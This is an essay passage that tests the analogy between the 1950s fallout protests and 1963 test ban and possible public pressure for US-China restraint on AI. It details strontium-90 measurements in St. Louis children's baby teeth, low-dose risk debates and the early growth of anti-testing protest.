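# The fallout protests and the 1963 nuclear test ban as an analogy for public pressure over AI

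## The 1963 test ban and the argument drawn from it

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. For most of the previous decade, people in many countries had worried about radioactive debris from the tests, and many had marched, petitioned and lobbied to stop them. This sequence suggests an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). If a measurable, traceable harm helped to end these tests, then a visible harm from AI that people could trace to its source might push the United States and China into restraint too. The argument rests on several claims, some about the 1950s and some about AI, and each could be true or false regardless of the others.

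### What the tests were for and what they left behind

Weapon designers tested to learn whether new bombs worked, and governments paid for the tests to keep up with each other. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) is a collection of declassified American documents. It describes how Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons), agreed with senior Pentagon officials that the country needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, still thought so in April 1963, when they argued for tests "in all environments". The Soviet military also pressed its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for tests.

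Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958, or about three a month. From 1951 to 1958, the United States tested 166 weapons in the atmosphere, the Soviet Union 82 and Britain 21. A moratorium, meaning a pause without a binding treaty, then held until the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons over 1961 and 1962, some of them underground. On 30 October 1961, the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb (equal to 50 million tons of TNT), which is still the largest test ever, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*. By then France had become the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon, and China was working towards its first bomb.

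Fallout is radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion that returns to the ground, either near the site within hours or worldwide over months and years. Close to a test, it can quickly make people ill, as it did the crew of the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat, in 1954. Far away, the doses are much too small for anyone to feel. But distant fallout includes strontium-90, a fission product with a half-life of about 29 years. The body stores it in bone and teeth because it behaves like calcium, so a child in Missouri could carry traces of a bomb exploded over the Pacific. A deep enough underground explosion leaves most of its debris in the rock, so governments could get rid of fallout without giving up testing.

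### What the treaty said, and the road to it

The treaty followed that physical distinction. Underground tests stayed legal as long as the debris did not leave the testing country, as The Vintage News' *Why Scientists Collected Radioactive Baby Teeth During the Cold War* (2022) mentions. Each side could check on the other from outside its territory, without the on-site inspections that Moscow opposed, according to Imperial Valley Press' *JFK's Arms Control Treaty Remains Major Milestone*. The negotiators had wanted a comprehensive ban that also covered underground tests, but they settled for less when they could not agree on inspections. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

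Most of the dates in this outline come from Burr and Montford.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 1954 (1 March local time) | The American "Bravo" test in the Pacific, at 15 megatons, spreads fallout over the Lucky Dragon |
| 1956 | Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, proposes an end to atmospheric tests and loses the election |
| End of March 1958 | The Soviet Union announces that it will stop testing on its own |
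| 22 August 1958 | President Dwight Eisenhower offers to halt American tests for a year if the others do the same |
| 31 October 1958 | Test ban talks open in Geneva |
| 1 May 1960 | Soviet forces shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hopes of a deal at the Paris summit that month collapse |
| 1 September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes testing; the United States follows underground two weeks later and in the atmosphere in spring 1962 |
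| October 1962 | The Cuban Missile Crisis brings the superpowers close to war |
| June 1963 | President John F. Kennedy calls for a new effort on a test ban in a speech at American University |
| 5 August 1963 | The three powers sign the partial test ban in Moscow |
| 7 October 1963 | Kennedy signs the ratification after a Senate vote of 80 to 19; the treaty takes effect on 10 October |

### The argument in seven premises

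The argument below is a reconstruction. Different people hold different parts of it, and none of the writers named in this section has combined all seven premises.

1. The harm could be measured. Laboratories could count the strontium-90 in milk, bone and teeth and report it as a number.
2. The harm could be traced to the tests. Strontium-90 comes from nuclear fission, so a worldwide rise pointed to bombs and to the few governments that were exploding them.
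3. Measurement and protest moved public opinion. People who had accepted the tests, or had never thought about them, came to want them stopped.
4. Opinion moved governments. Leaders agreed to the treaty at least partly because of what their publics, or the publics of other countries, thought of them.
5. Rivals could restrain themselves together. Two governments that expected each other to cheat found a limit that both could accept and check.
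6. The restraint reduced the danger that mattered. The treaty made people safer from nuclear weapons, and did more than clean up one side effect of building them.
7. AI is alike in these respects.

The historical half of the argument has defenders who never mention AI. *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* traces the treaty from measurements in children's teeth, through public opposition, to the leaders who signed it. Its publisher, the Union of Concerned Scientists, is an advocacy group with an interest in the lesson that science plus advocacy works. *Collecting data on a global scale* (2024), a scholarly article, makes the weaker claim that three programmes for collecting fallout data helped to turn the tide. One of the three belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, so the dispute was not simply between citizens who had data and a government that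 lacked it. Other accounts give the public a smaller part. Imperial Valley Press attributes the treaty to the standing Kennedy gained in the Cuban crisis and to his bargaining in the Senate, while Burr and Montford give great weight to American fear of a Chinese bomb.

If all seven premises hold, it follows that a measurable, traceable AI harm, with organised people to publicise it, *could* bring about joint restraint between the United States and China, and that this restraint would make the world safer from AI. It does not follow that it would. The test ban is one case, and one case can establish that something is possible without saying much about how often it happens. The number of premises matters as well. Someone who gave each of them an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would put the whole argument at about 21 per cent. (They are not really independent, since a harm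 that nobody can measure is also hard to trace.)

Some of the argument can hold even if one of its premises fails. If an AI harm is real but nobody can measure it, or trace it to a particular system and the company behind it, people may still protest, and protest may still work. But the fallout case would be a poor guide to how, because so much of that campaign relied on measurements of a harm whose source was obvious. If opinion never moved governments, and Kennedy and Khrushchev signed for strategic reasons, the treaty is still evidence that enemies can agree to stop something dangerous, but not that protest helps. Measurement might keep some value even then, because officials also read laboratory reports.

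If rival countries cannot agree on shared limits, public pressure can still win rules at home. But campaigners would then be asking one country to accept limits its competitor does not, which is a much harder request when both governments see the technology as a source of power.

The sixth premise is the most awkward one to be wrong about, because the campaign would still look like a success. Fallout was the visible harm of testing, but nuclear war was the larger danger. Burr and Montford credit the treaty with improving public health, but also conclude that it made arms development easier for the superpowers by making underground tests routine. An AI campaign could similarly win a rule against a visible harm while leaving frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day and the work of building them, largely unaffected.

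The claim that AI is like nuclear testing combines six claims, one for each of the argument's other claims. AI could resemble nuclear testing in the rivalry involved but differ from it in everything to do with measurement, so debating whether AI is "like" nuclear weapons in general will not settle much here.

### Who compares AI with nuclear history

Many people have drawn on nuclear history to discuss AI, but mostly on other examples. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. The examples include the Baruch Plan of 1946, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. The review discusses neither the 1963 treaty nor the fallout protests.

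Hatz also defends the comparison against the common complaint that the two technologies are too different. Many authors, Hatz argues, use nuclear history for purposes that do not need a close likeness, such as finding terms to describe rivalry, avoiding schemes that failed, and making radical proposals respectable. That defence seems right for much of the literature, but it does little to support the argument from fallout, which uses the past to judge what would probably work and so does need a close likeness.

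The Baruch Plan is the most useful case for anyone interested in early and ambitious control. The United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work and its raw materials, and the Soviet Union refused. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about AI. They found that radical schemes can win wide support which then proves "tenuous and fleeting", according to extracts in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. *Cold War to Code War*, from the campaign group ControlAI, presents the plan as the alternative to decades of near misses. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, from September 2026, is more pessimistic. It compares Moscow's suspicion that the plan would lock in an American lead with China's recent interpretation of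 American calls for an AI slowdown, and adds that states built the bomb whereas companies are building AI.

People who want an institution usually model it on the IAEA, which was founded in 1957 and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, both suggested an AI equivalent in 2023. Afina and Lewis (2023) answered in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the technologies are too different in kind. Klyman and Piliero objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that AI development is spread over tens of firms and countries, which makes it far harder to contain. RAND, the American research organisation, leaves the question more open. It says that how well older models fit will depend on how AI develops, including whether it keeps needing large resources and physical assets that can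 be monitored.

Drafters of AI treaties look to arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) attributes the arms reductions between Washington and Moscow to strategic stability, reciprocity and the knowledge of expert communities. This explanation leaves out voters. More recently, Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, called for an AI treaty with inspections modeled on US-Soviet ones. Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026) reports his proposal and expresses concern that such comparisons treat the nuclear danger as already solved.

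A few sources on AI do cite the 1963 treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) mentions it in the notes to its limits on AI training. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also used the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone as precedents, but warned that they show only that similar things have happened "to some extent". A WWSG column on military AI, *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, treats the test ban as a late result of the American proposal of 1946, and so as a reason for patience. None of these uses depends on why governments signed. In contrast, *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026) argues that a country can hardly hide a nuclear test today, even an underground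 one, but could hide frontier AI development. This challenges the premise that rivals could restrain themselves together.

Published arguments about AI that draw on the fallout protests themselves are hard to find. The closest is The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, adapted from a book of September 2026, which draws on the later nuclear freeze movement. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About two years later an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York in support, and polls put backing for a two-sided freeze at 70 per cent or more. The movement never got its freeze, and Ronald Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who had endorsed it. *Freeze AI!* nevertheless credits the campaign with turning Reagan towards arms control and preparing the way for cuts of more than 80 per cent in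 both arsenals. The freeze case covers only part of the argument from fallout, because the campaign was driven by fear of war and did not rest on measurements of harm to the marchers' own children.

Other anti-nuclear campaigns have also come up in discussions of AI activism, including two that each put pressure on a single government. Protesters in Kazakhstan forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, and public opposition in Sweden helped end a Swedish bomb programme in the 1960s.

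Parts of the argument also appear without the history of nuclear testing. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, applies the fourth premise to AI in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. It argues that organised constituencies change what is politically possible for policymakers, even those who already agree with them. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is closer to the idea that a visible harm can stand in for a larger one. It suggests that public anger over lost jobs might slow AI down before people come to fear superintelligence. Its precedents include nuclear power, geoengineering and genetically modified crops in Europe, but not nuclear testing.

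## How strontium-90 was measured in children's teeth and what it proved

People who argue from fallout usually start with a figure from St. Louis, where children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their baby teeth as children born in 1950. The figure is roughly right, but nobody could have known it when the three governments signed the treaty. The increase laboratories had found by then was smaller, though still enough to show that bomb debris was getting into children. Baby teeth could not show whether the debris was making any of them ill.

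### From the bomb to the bone

A large explosion throws much of its debris into the stratosphere, where it can stay for months or years. As it sinks, rain and snow wash it onto soil and grass. Plants absorb strontium-90 much as they absorb calcium, and cows that eat the plants pass some of both elements into their milk. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet that the St. Louis organisers produced in about 1960, attributed about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet to milk.

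The body absorbs strontium in place of calcium, but usually less readily. Harold Rosenthal, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, spent more than a decade working out the difference. In his 1972 paper, *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, he estimated that a fetus ended up with about 18 per cent as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as its mother's food contained. He used 80 per cent for bottle-fed babies and 35 per cent for older children. Babies therefore had very little protection from strontium-90 in their first year, when they were building their skeletons.

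Scientists reported the results in strontium units. One unit is one picocurie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium (newspapers of the time called a picocurie a "micromicrocurie"). A picocurie is 0.037 radioactive decays per second, so at one strontium unit, a gram of calcium produces one decay about every 27 seconds. A front baby tooth with, say, a tenth of a gram of calcium would produce one every four and a half minutes, which is why no laboratory of the period could get a useful reading from a single tooth.

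### Project Sunshine

The US government was measuring strontium-90 in people years before any citizens' group was. In the early 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how many weapons a country could explode before the fallout endangered people everywhere, and it set up a secret programme, Project Sunshine, to find out. Alvarez and Mangano (2021), in *I gave my baby tooth to science*, report that the programme gathered more than 1,500 human samples. Many came from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. (Joseph Mangano directs the organisation that now owns the surviving St. Louis teeth, so he has an interest in their importance.)

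*Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) reports that the amount of strontium-90 in bones varied from place to place and that infants and children had higher concentrations than adults. In January 1955 the bones of stillborn babies had about 0.3 strontium units, while the new bone that living children under five were forming had about 2. The University of Chicago tested a few batches of teeth collected in 1954. The programme also measured milk, including some from around St. Louis in 1955.

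The commission still denied in public that the tests harmed anyone's health. As Burr and Montford point out, its own internal studies were raising questions about strontium-90 in food at the time. In November 1954, for example, John Bugher, who ran the commission's biology and medicine division, privately told its advisers that strontium-90 in New York's milk had risen and cautioned against using milk from heavily contaminated areas.

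After strontium-90 levels in milk rose in April 1957, the US Public Health Service began testing milk supplies in New York, Cincinnati, Sacramento, Salt Lake City and St. Louis. It published the results in 1958, and St. Louis had the highest level of the five cities.

### How St. Louis collected its teeth

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that health agencies everywhere collect baby teeth and measure their radioactivity. Teeth had two advantages over bone. Bone samples were scarce because they came from corpses, and living bone constantly replaces its minerals, whereas the crown of a baby tooth forms in less than a year and then keeps the same strontium and calcium.

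Children lose their front teeth at about seven, so the teeth falling out in 1958 had formed in about 1951, before the first hydrogen bombs. Anyone who wanted a strontium-90 baseline had to collect those teeth before parents threw them away.

The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, founded that spring, took up the idea in December. Just over half of its 185 founding members were women, and 36 were doctors, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. Louise Reiss, a physician with the city health department, directed the survey. Accounts differ on how political the survey was. Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* states that the committee never took an official position on testing, though many members openly opposed it. Alvarez and Mangano say the survey deliberately combined research and campaigning, and Barry Commoner, a biologist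 who co-founded the committee, wanted a ban.

Much of the money came from a federal agency, the Public Health Service, although another federal agency would have found the measurements inconvenient. The Service gave the university's dental school a five-year grant of $197,454 for a laboratory. The Danforth Foundation and a local leukaemia charity also contributed.

Reiss wanted 50,000 teeth a year. She met with school superintendents, dentists and librarians, while volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores. Children's television programmes promoted the survey, and the mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week. Each donor got a button reading "I gave my tooth to science". The survey collected almost 15,000 teeth in its first year and another 10,000 in one month in spring 1960. By 1970 it had collected about 300,000, or 320,000 by some accounts.

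The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014), which draws on the survey's papers, describes how the survey handled the teeth it received. Volunteers put each tooth in a numbered envelope, clipped on a card with the child's details, and telephoned the family if anything was missing. A dentist then examined the tooth and noted its root, cavities and fillings. One dentist complained that his latest boxes were the worst he had ever had, with bent cards packed upside down and backwards.

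The survey grouped the teeth by type, by the child's date and place of birth, and by whether the child had been breastfed or bottle-fed. It then sent pooled samples to Isotopes Incorporated, a commercial laboratory in New Jersey. The university's own laboratory did not start work until 1961. Its detector sat behind steel plates cut from a First World War battleship, presumably because newer steel can itself be radioactive.

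A Finnish study shows how faint the signal was. In *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963*, Rytömaa made 73 samples from 2,662 teeth. She burned the teeth to ash at 600°C, dissolved six grams of ash in acid for each sample and counted the decays for six hours. Her detector registered about 12 counts a minute with no strontium-90 present, and most tooth samples added between 4 and 17.

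Because the survey pooled teeth, it could describe children born in a certain year but not any individual child. Many parents wanted to know about their own child. One asked the committee for any results on strontium-90 in "our children and what it is doing".

### What the measurements showed

Reiss's *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, published in *Science* in November 1961, gave the first results, drawing on 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. Among bottle-fed children, the level in incisors rose from 0.188 strontium units for those born in the second half of 1951 to 0.588 for those born in the second half of 1954. Reiss also found that the same child's growing teeth and bones take up strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio. This finding mattered more for the health question than the rise did, because strontium-90 does its damage in bone.

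Rosenthal later confirmed the match in fetuses. In 62 comparisons of tooth buds with jawbone from the same fetus, the ratio averaged 0.99. He also showed that anyone who knew the strontium-90 in local milk could predict the amount in teeth with a simple equation:

strontium units in the tooth = K × strontium units in milk

K depends on how much of the crown grows before birth, when the mother's body keeps out most of the strontium, and how much grows afterwards. About 32 per cent of an incisor forms before birth and 68 per cent after it. A pregnant woman's whole diet contained about 1.6 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as milk did, while a bottle-fed baby's diet was essentially milk. With the percentages from earlier, that gives:

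K = (0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18) + (0.68 × 1.0 × 0.8) = 0.64

Rosenthal measured a slope of 0.63 in incisors. For second molars, which form almost entirely after birth, the same calculation gives 0.77, which matches his measurement. The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because he chose the 80 per cent figure for bottle-fed babies as a plausible middle value. But the straight line held both as fallout rose and as it fell, which a lucky guess would not explain.

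Strontium-90 levels in St. Louis incisors rose from 2.19 units for births in 1956 to 3.46 for births in 1958. They peaked at 10.6 in late 1963 and early 1964, when second molars reached 14.6. Levels in milk had already peaked, at a monthly average of 38 units in June 1963.

The tooth survey was done in St. Louis because the people who thought of it were there. The city was less exceptional than its reputation suggests. Its milk was the most contaminated of five cities, but in 1957 children in East Texas and New Orleans had 23 per cent more strontium-90 in their teeth than St. Louis children. Californian children had a little over half as much as those in St. Louis.

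Reiss found no appreciable difference in strontium-90 between breast-fed and bottle-fed children, but two years later Rosenthal and two colleagues found about 25 per cent less in the breast-fed ones.

### Fifty times as much, but known too late

Published accounts give very different figures for the increase, mostly because they compare different birth years. The table also shows when the youngest children in each comparison turned six or seven, the age at which front teeth normally fall out.

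| Reported rise | Births compared | Youngest children turn six or seven | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 3-fold | 1951 and 1954 | 1960–61 | Reiss |
| About 14-fold | 1949 and 1957 | 1963–64 | Rosenthal's 1963 paper, as summarised by Rytömaa |
| 20- to 80-fold | 1950 and 1963 | 1969–70 | Rosenthal's 1969 paper, as summarised by Alvarez and Mangano |
| 50-fold | 1950 and 1963 | 1969–70 | Mangano |
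| 100-fold | 1945 and 1965 | 1971–72 | Washington University in St. Louis |

Some accounts of Reiss's paper say that strontium-90 "almost tripled". That fits the rise in the average from about 0.20 for births in 1952 to about 0.57 for births in 1954. Measured from 1951, the average slightly more than tripled.

The larger multiples are less stable because they are calculated by dividing by a number close to zero. Rosenthal called the amounts before 1950 "negligible". The peak of 10.6 units is 53 times a baseline of 0.2 but 106 times a baseline of 0.1, and a difference of 0.1 was hard to measure. This is probably why estimates based on the same laboratory's data range from 20-fold to 80-fold. Fifty-fold is a fair rough summary. Medical Xpress (2009) gives that figure for births in 1964 instead of 1963, which makes little difference because the peak fell across the two years.

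The 100-fold figure is more doubtful. The survey stopped collecting teeth in 1970, when children born in 1965 were about five and few had lost a tooth. Harold Blumenthal, who supervised the university's laboratory, once estimated a hundred-fold increase for one-year-olds, but only if nuclear testing had continued at its 1962 rate through 1965. The published figure may come from this projection, though that is a guess.

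According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the survey announced in 1963 that strontium-90 uptake had increased thirty-fold since 1951. That figure is hard to derive from the published tooth data. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Study* reports a similar increase between children born in 1947 and those born in 1958, and attributes it to a 1966 paper. Either the survey announced interim results that it never published, or someone has misdated the later figure to 1963.

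The dates matter for the argument from fallout because the treaty came before anyone could test the teeth of children born in 1963. The children losing their front teeth in August 1963 had been born in about 1956. Those born in 1963 were at most infants, too young to have shed teeth or had decayed ones pulled. Rytömaa wrote in December 1970 that nobody had yet reported strontium-90 values for children born in 1963 or later, but Alvarez and Mangano credit Rosenthal with such a figure in 1969. On either account, the first figure came at least five years after the treaty.

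Even so, the two facts often appear together. UNC Gillings School's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity to understand* (2021) gives the 50-fold figure and then says that "these findings" went to Kennedy and the Senate, which is impossible. The Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that the survey probably contributed to Eisenhower's decision to pause testing, but the pause began before the survey had collected any teeth. If the survey helped persuade Kennedy, it did so with the smaller increases reported by Reiss (about threefold) and Rosenthal (about fourteenfold).

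Milk and fetal tissue provided officials with quicker evidence about babies born in 1963 than teeth did. Laboratories tested milk every month, and Rosenthal, Austin and colleagues measured fetal tissue in St. Louis from 1961 to 1966. Baby teeth took longer to yield results, but they were the evidence that families had helped collect.

### Tracing the strontium, and failing to trace the cancers

The strontium-90 in teeth was easy to trace to nuclear weapons. Teeth from before the atomic age had essentially none, and Rytömaa used teeth collected before 1940 as her blank samples. The timing also fits. In Helsinki, the average was about 2.6 units for children born in 1958, and it stayed there for births in 1959 and 1960, after the superpowers had stopped testing in late 1958. After testing resumed in 1961, it rose to 4.9 for births in 1962 and 6.8 for births in 1963. Rytömaa had no part in the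 St. Louis campaign and her country had no nuclear weapons, so her results are a useful check on the St. Louis survey, whose organisers were campaigners.

Researchers could not tell from a tooth which country's bombs had produced the strontium-90 in it. Much of the strontium-90 in St. Louis children's teeth came from a worldwide mixture of American, Soviet and British debris. German children born between 1952 and 1954 had about as much in their teeth as St. Louis children of the same age. Several accounts blame the Nevada tests, and some of the debris in St. Louis surely did come from there. The source hardly mattered to the campaign, because it aimed to stop every country's tests.

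Strontium-90 can cause cancer, but so can many other things, and no test could have shown whether fallout caused a particular tumour, because a tumour caused by fallout looks the same as one with another cause. Medical Xpress describes parents who believe that fallout may have contributed to their son's death from cancer, and they could be right. His doctor called him a "mystery patient".

The St. Louis results showed that children had been exposed to strontium-90. Finding it in a child's jaw is alarming, and a parent does not need evidence of deaths to object to it, but it is evidence of harm only if one also knows what small doses do.

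Measuring strontium-90 also missed other fallout. It is one of more than 100 radioactive products in fallout, and scientists chose it largely because it lasts long enough to measure. Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid, has a half-life of only eight days and can't be measured in a tooth years later. Yet Bugher told the commission's advisers in 1954 that one series of Pacific tests had given everyone in the United States a measurable thyroid dose. That dose was nearly half of what the National Cancer Institute later estimated for 100 tests in Nevada.

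### The argument over small doses

Everyone agreed that large doses of radiation cause cancer, but they disagreed about the effect of doses hundreds or thousands of times smaller. One possibility is that there is a threshold, a dose below which the body repairs the damage and nobody gets ill. The other, called the linear no-threshold model, is that risk is proportional to dose, so half the dose carries half the risk and even a very small dose carries some.

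The Public Health Service relied on a threshold when it reassured St. Louis that someone who drank the city's milk for life would get only about a quarter of the safe lifetime exposure. The Atomic Energy Commission was similarly reassuring, as was Edward Teller, the physicist who had done most to develop the hydrogen bomb. Teller argued that nobody had shown any harm from doses as small as those from worldwide fallout, and he compared the danger to being very slightly overweight.

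Linus Pauling, the chemist behind a petition against testing that thousands of scientists signed, disagreed. He argued that if there is no safe dose, a risk too small to worry any one person still produces many victims when everyone on Earth shares it. He called strontium-90 "a new hazard to the human race".

Nobody had observed the deaths, as Teller said, but this was weak evidence for a threshold because the deaths would have been undetectable even if Pauling was right. Pauling was extrapolating from people who had received large doses to doses for which there were no data. Some of the press went well beyond him. In November 1956 *Newsweek* suggested that the tests might already have doomed "countless of the world's children" to incurable cancer, which no measurement supported.

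Later history mostly supports Pauling. According to the Appendix, the linear model is the consensus, and regulators use it. But Burr and Montford note that scientists still debate the effect of low doses. In 1972 Rosenthal, who had measured more of these teeth than almost anyone, wrote that the biological effects to expect from such levels were "unknown at present".

### Deaths that no one could count

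A rough calculation shows why Pauling worried and why Teller could point to an absence of evidence. It multiplies the number of people by their average dose and by the risk per unit of dose. The dose is measured in sieverts, which weight radiation by the harm it does.

Take 160 million Americans, about the population in the mid-1950s. Suppose that each received one thousandth of a sievert from fallout over a lifetime, roughly what natural sources deliver in four or five months. Radiation protection bodies commonly assume about a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, based mostly on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Then:

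160,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 8,000 deaths

The dose here is an approximate round number, not a measurement. Doubling it would double the estimated deaths, and if the threshold for harm were above it, there would be no deaths. Pauling and Teller were therefore disputing the last number in the multiplication, the risk per unit of dose, which could not be determined by measuring baby teeth, however many were collected.

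Eight thousand deaths is a terrible toll for a testing programme, but it would be hard to detect in cancer statistics. About a fifth of those 160 million people, or 32 million, would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone would make that total vary by about 5,000 in either direction. Fallout would raise one person's chance of dying of cancer from 20 per cent to 20.005 per cent. If changes in smoking raised it to 20.1 per cent, that would mean 160,000 more deaths, twenty times the effect of fallout. The fallout deaths would also be spread over several decades, and there was no unexposed country to compare with.

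Official estimates are of the same order of magnitude. Burr and Montford cite a federal study completed in 2001 which tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths. Alvarez and Mangano cite a federal estimate of 15,000 deaths, reported in 2002, and say it left out radioactive material that people breathed in or ate. Mangano adds that the federal estimates did not appear in peer-reviewed journals.

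Thyroid cancer is usually survivable, so cases should be counted separately from deaths. The National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests caused between 11,300 and 212,000 cases, and the figure usually quoted is 49,000. The upper estimate is almost nineteen times the lower one, even though this was among the best-studied effects of fallout.

The economist Keith Meyers produced a much higher estimate in 2017 by comparing death rates with estimated iodine-131 in milk. He put excess American deaths from 1951 to 1973 at 395,000 to 695,000, at least 26 times the higher of the two federal estimates. His method does not assume a risk per sievert, so it could pick up effects that the standard calculation misses, but it could also pick up any other differences between places with more and less fallout. Meyers also roughly calculated that the treaty saved between 11.7 and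 24 million American lives. The upper figure equals about 13 years of deaths from all causes in the United States at the time, and it should probably not be used as evidence.

The harm was much easier to see close to the tests. After the American explosions of 1954, more than 84 people on the Marshall Islands atolls of Rongelap and Uterik received doses comparable to those of Japanese bomb survivors. Government studies later documented high rates of thyroid disease there. The extra illness stood out because the doses were large and the population was small, whereas in St. Louis it would not have been noticeable among ordinary cases.

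### What became of the teeth

The original survey never followed the children's health. Some of its organisers wanted to, but they could not measure single teeth accurately enough. Other countries kept measuring after St. Louis stopped. The Swiss government began with children born in 1950 and, after a gap, restarted its programme after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth* credits the programme with reassuring the Swiss that Chernobyl had not significantly contaminated their food with strontium-90. In Japan, *Radioactivity and radionuclides in deciduous teeth formed before the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant accident* reports at most about 0.055 strontium units. The St. Louis incisors peaked at nearly 200 times that level.

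In 2001, staff at Washington University found boxes of untested teeth in a storage bunker outside the city. Neither the biology department nor Commoner wanted them, and Commoner suggested giving them to the Radiation and Public Health Project, Mangano's group, which campaigns mainly about nuclear reactors. The collection contained nearly 100,000 teeth, still attached to cards with the donors' details, so researchers could at last connect a tooth with what later happened to its donor.

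In 2011 the group published a first attempt. It compared 20 incisors from men born between 1958 and 1960 who had died of cancer by the age of 50 with 40 from healthy men of the same age. The teeth of the men who had died contained more than twice as much strontium-90. The difference was statistically significant, but fallout is unlikely to explain it. If the standard risk estimates are even roughly right, almost all of those men would have died of cancer without any fallout, so their teeth should contain about as much strontium-90 as the healthy men's. Either the estimates are far too low or the two very small groups differed for some other reason. Mangano himself described the results as "not yet conclusive", and by 2021 nobody had tried to replicate them.

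Mangano, Gaus and colleagues (2023), in *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths*, have since used the teeth to estimate a national death toll. The estimate also requires a figure for the risk per unit of dose, which the teeth can't provide.

The largest current project uses the teeth to study how exposure to heavy metals in early life affects health in old age. Marc Weisskopf at Harvard obtained a five-year federal grant for it in 2019. The surviving teeth come from an estimated 35,000 people, and a little over 5,000 of them have enrolled. Weisskopf's team is asking 1,000 participants for blood and toenail clippings to supplement the teeth they donated as children.

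## How protest against testing grew, 1954 to 1963

The protests began after doctors saw that 23 fishermen were ill, more than seven years before anyone published results from the St. Louis teeth. By the time the first results appeared in November 1961, a presidential candidate had campaigned on the issue, thousands of scientists had signed a petition, and women in dozens of American cities had gone on strike for a day.

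### Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

Earlier explosions had caused little protest. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) found that the opposition to the two American tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946 came from a small veterans' group and a few dozen socialists. The American tests of 1948, the first Soviet test in 1949 and the first British one in 1952 did not provoke the general public either. People did sometimes suspect the bombs of doing damage, but they were not always correct about what kind. In 1953 the Gallup poll asked Americans whether the explosions in Nevada had caused that spring's heavy rains and tornadoes.

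Bravo, the first test in the Castle series, was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Boyer (1984) writes in *From Activism to Apathy* that the 1954 series spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. The Lucky Dragon was fishing about 85 miles from the Bravo explosion, outside the zone the Americans had told ships to avoid. White ash fell on the deck for hours. Within days the crew had nausea and burns, and later their hair fell out.

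The boat reached its home port two weeks after the test, and some of its tuna went to market before anyone checked it. Inspectors with Geiger counters then found radioactive fish from other boats, and many people in Japan stopped eating tuna. Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died that September. His Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis from his blood transfusions.

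The public knew the fishermen's names and had seen their photographs, and the men fell ill so soon after the explosion that hardly anyone doubted the cause. They had been doing their ordinary work in a place they had good reason to think was safe. No one could identify any victims of worldwide fallout, because any cancers it caused looked like all the others.

The Lucky Dragon crew's exposure was very weak evidence about the fallout in American milk, because their doses were probably thousands of times larger than any child's in St. Louis. But their case made people who had never heard of fallout think of it as something that fell on bystanders.

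### A standstill, a petition and an election

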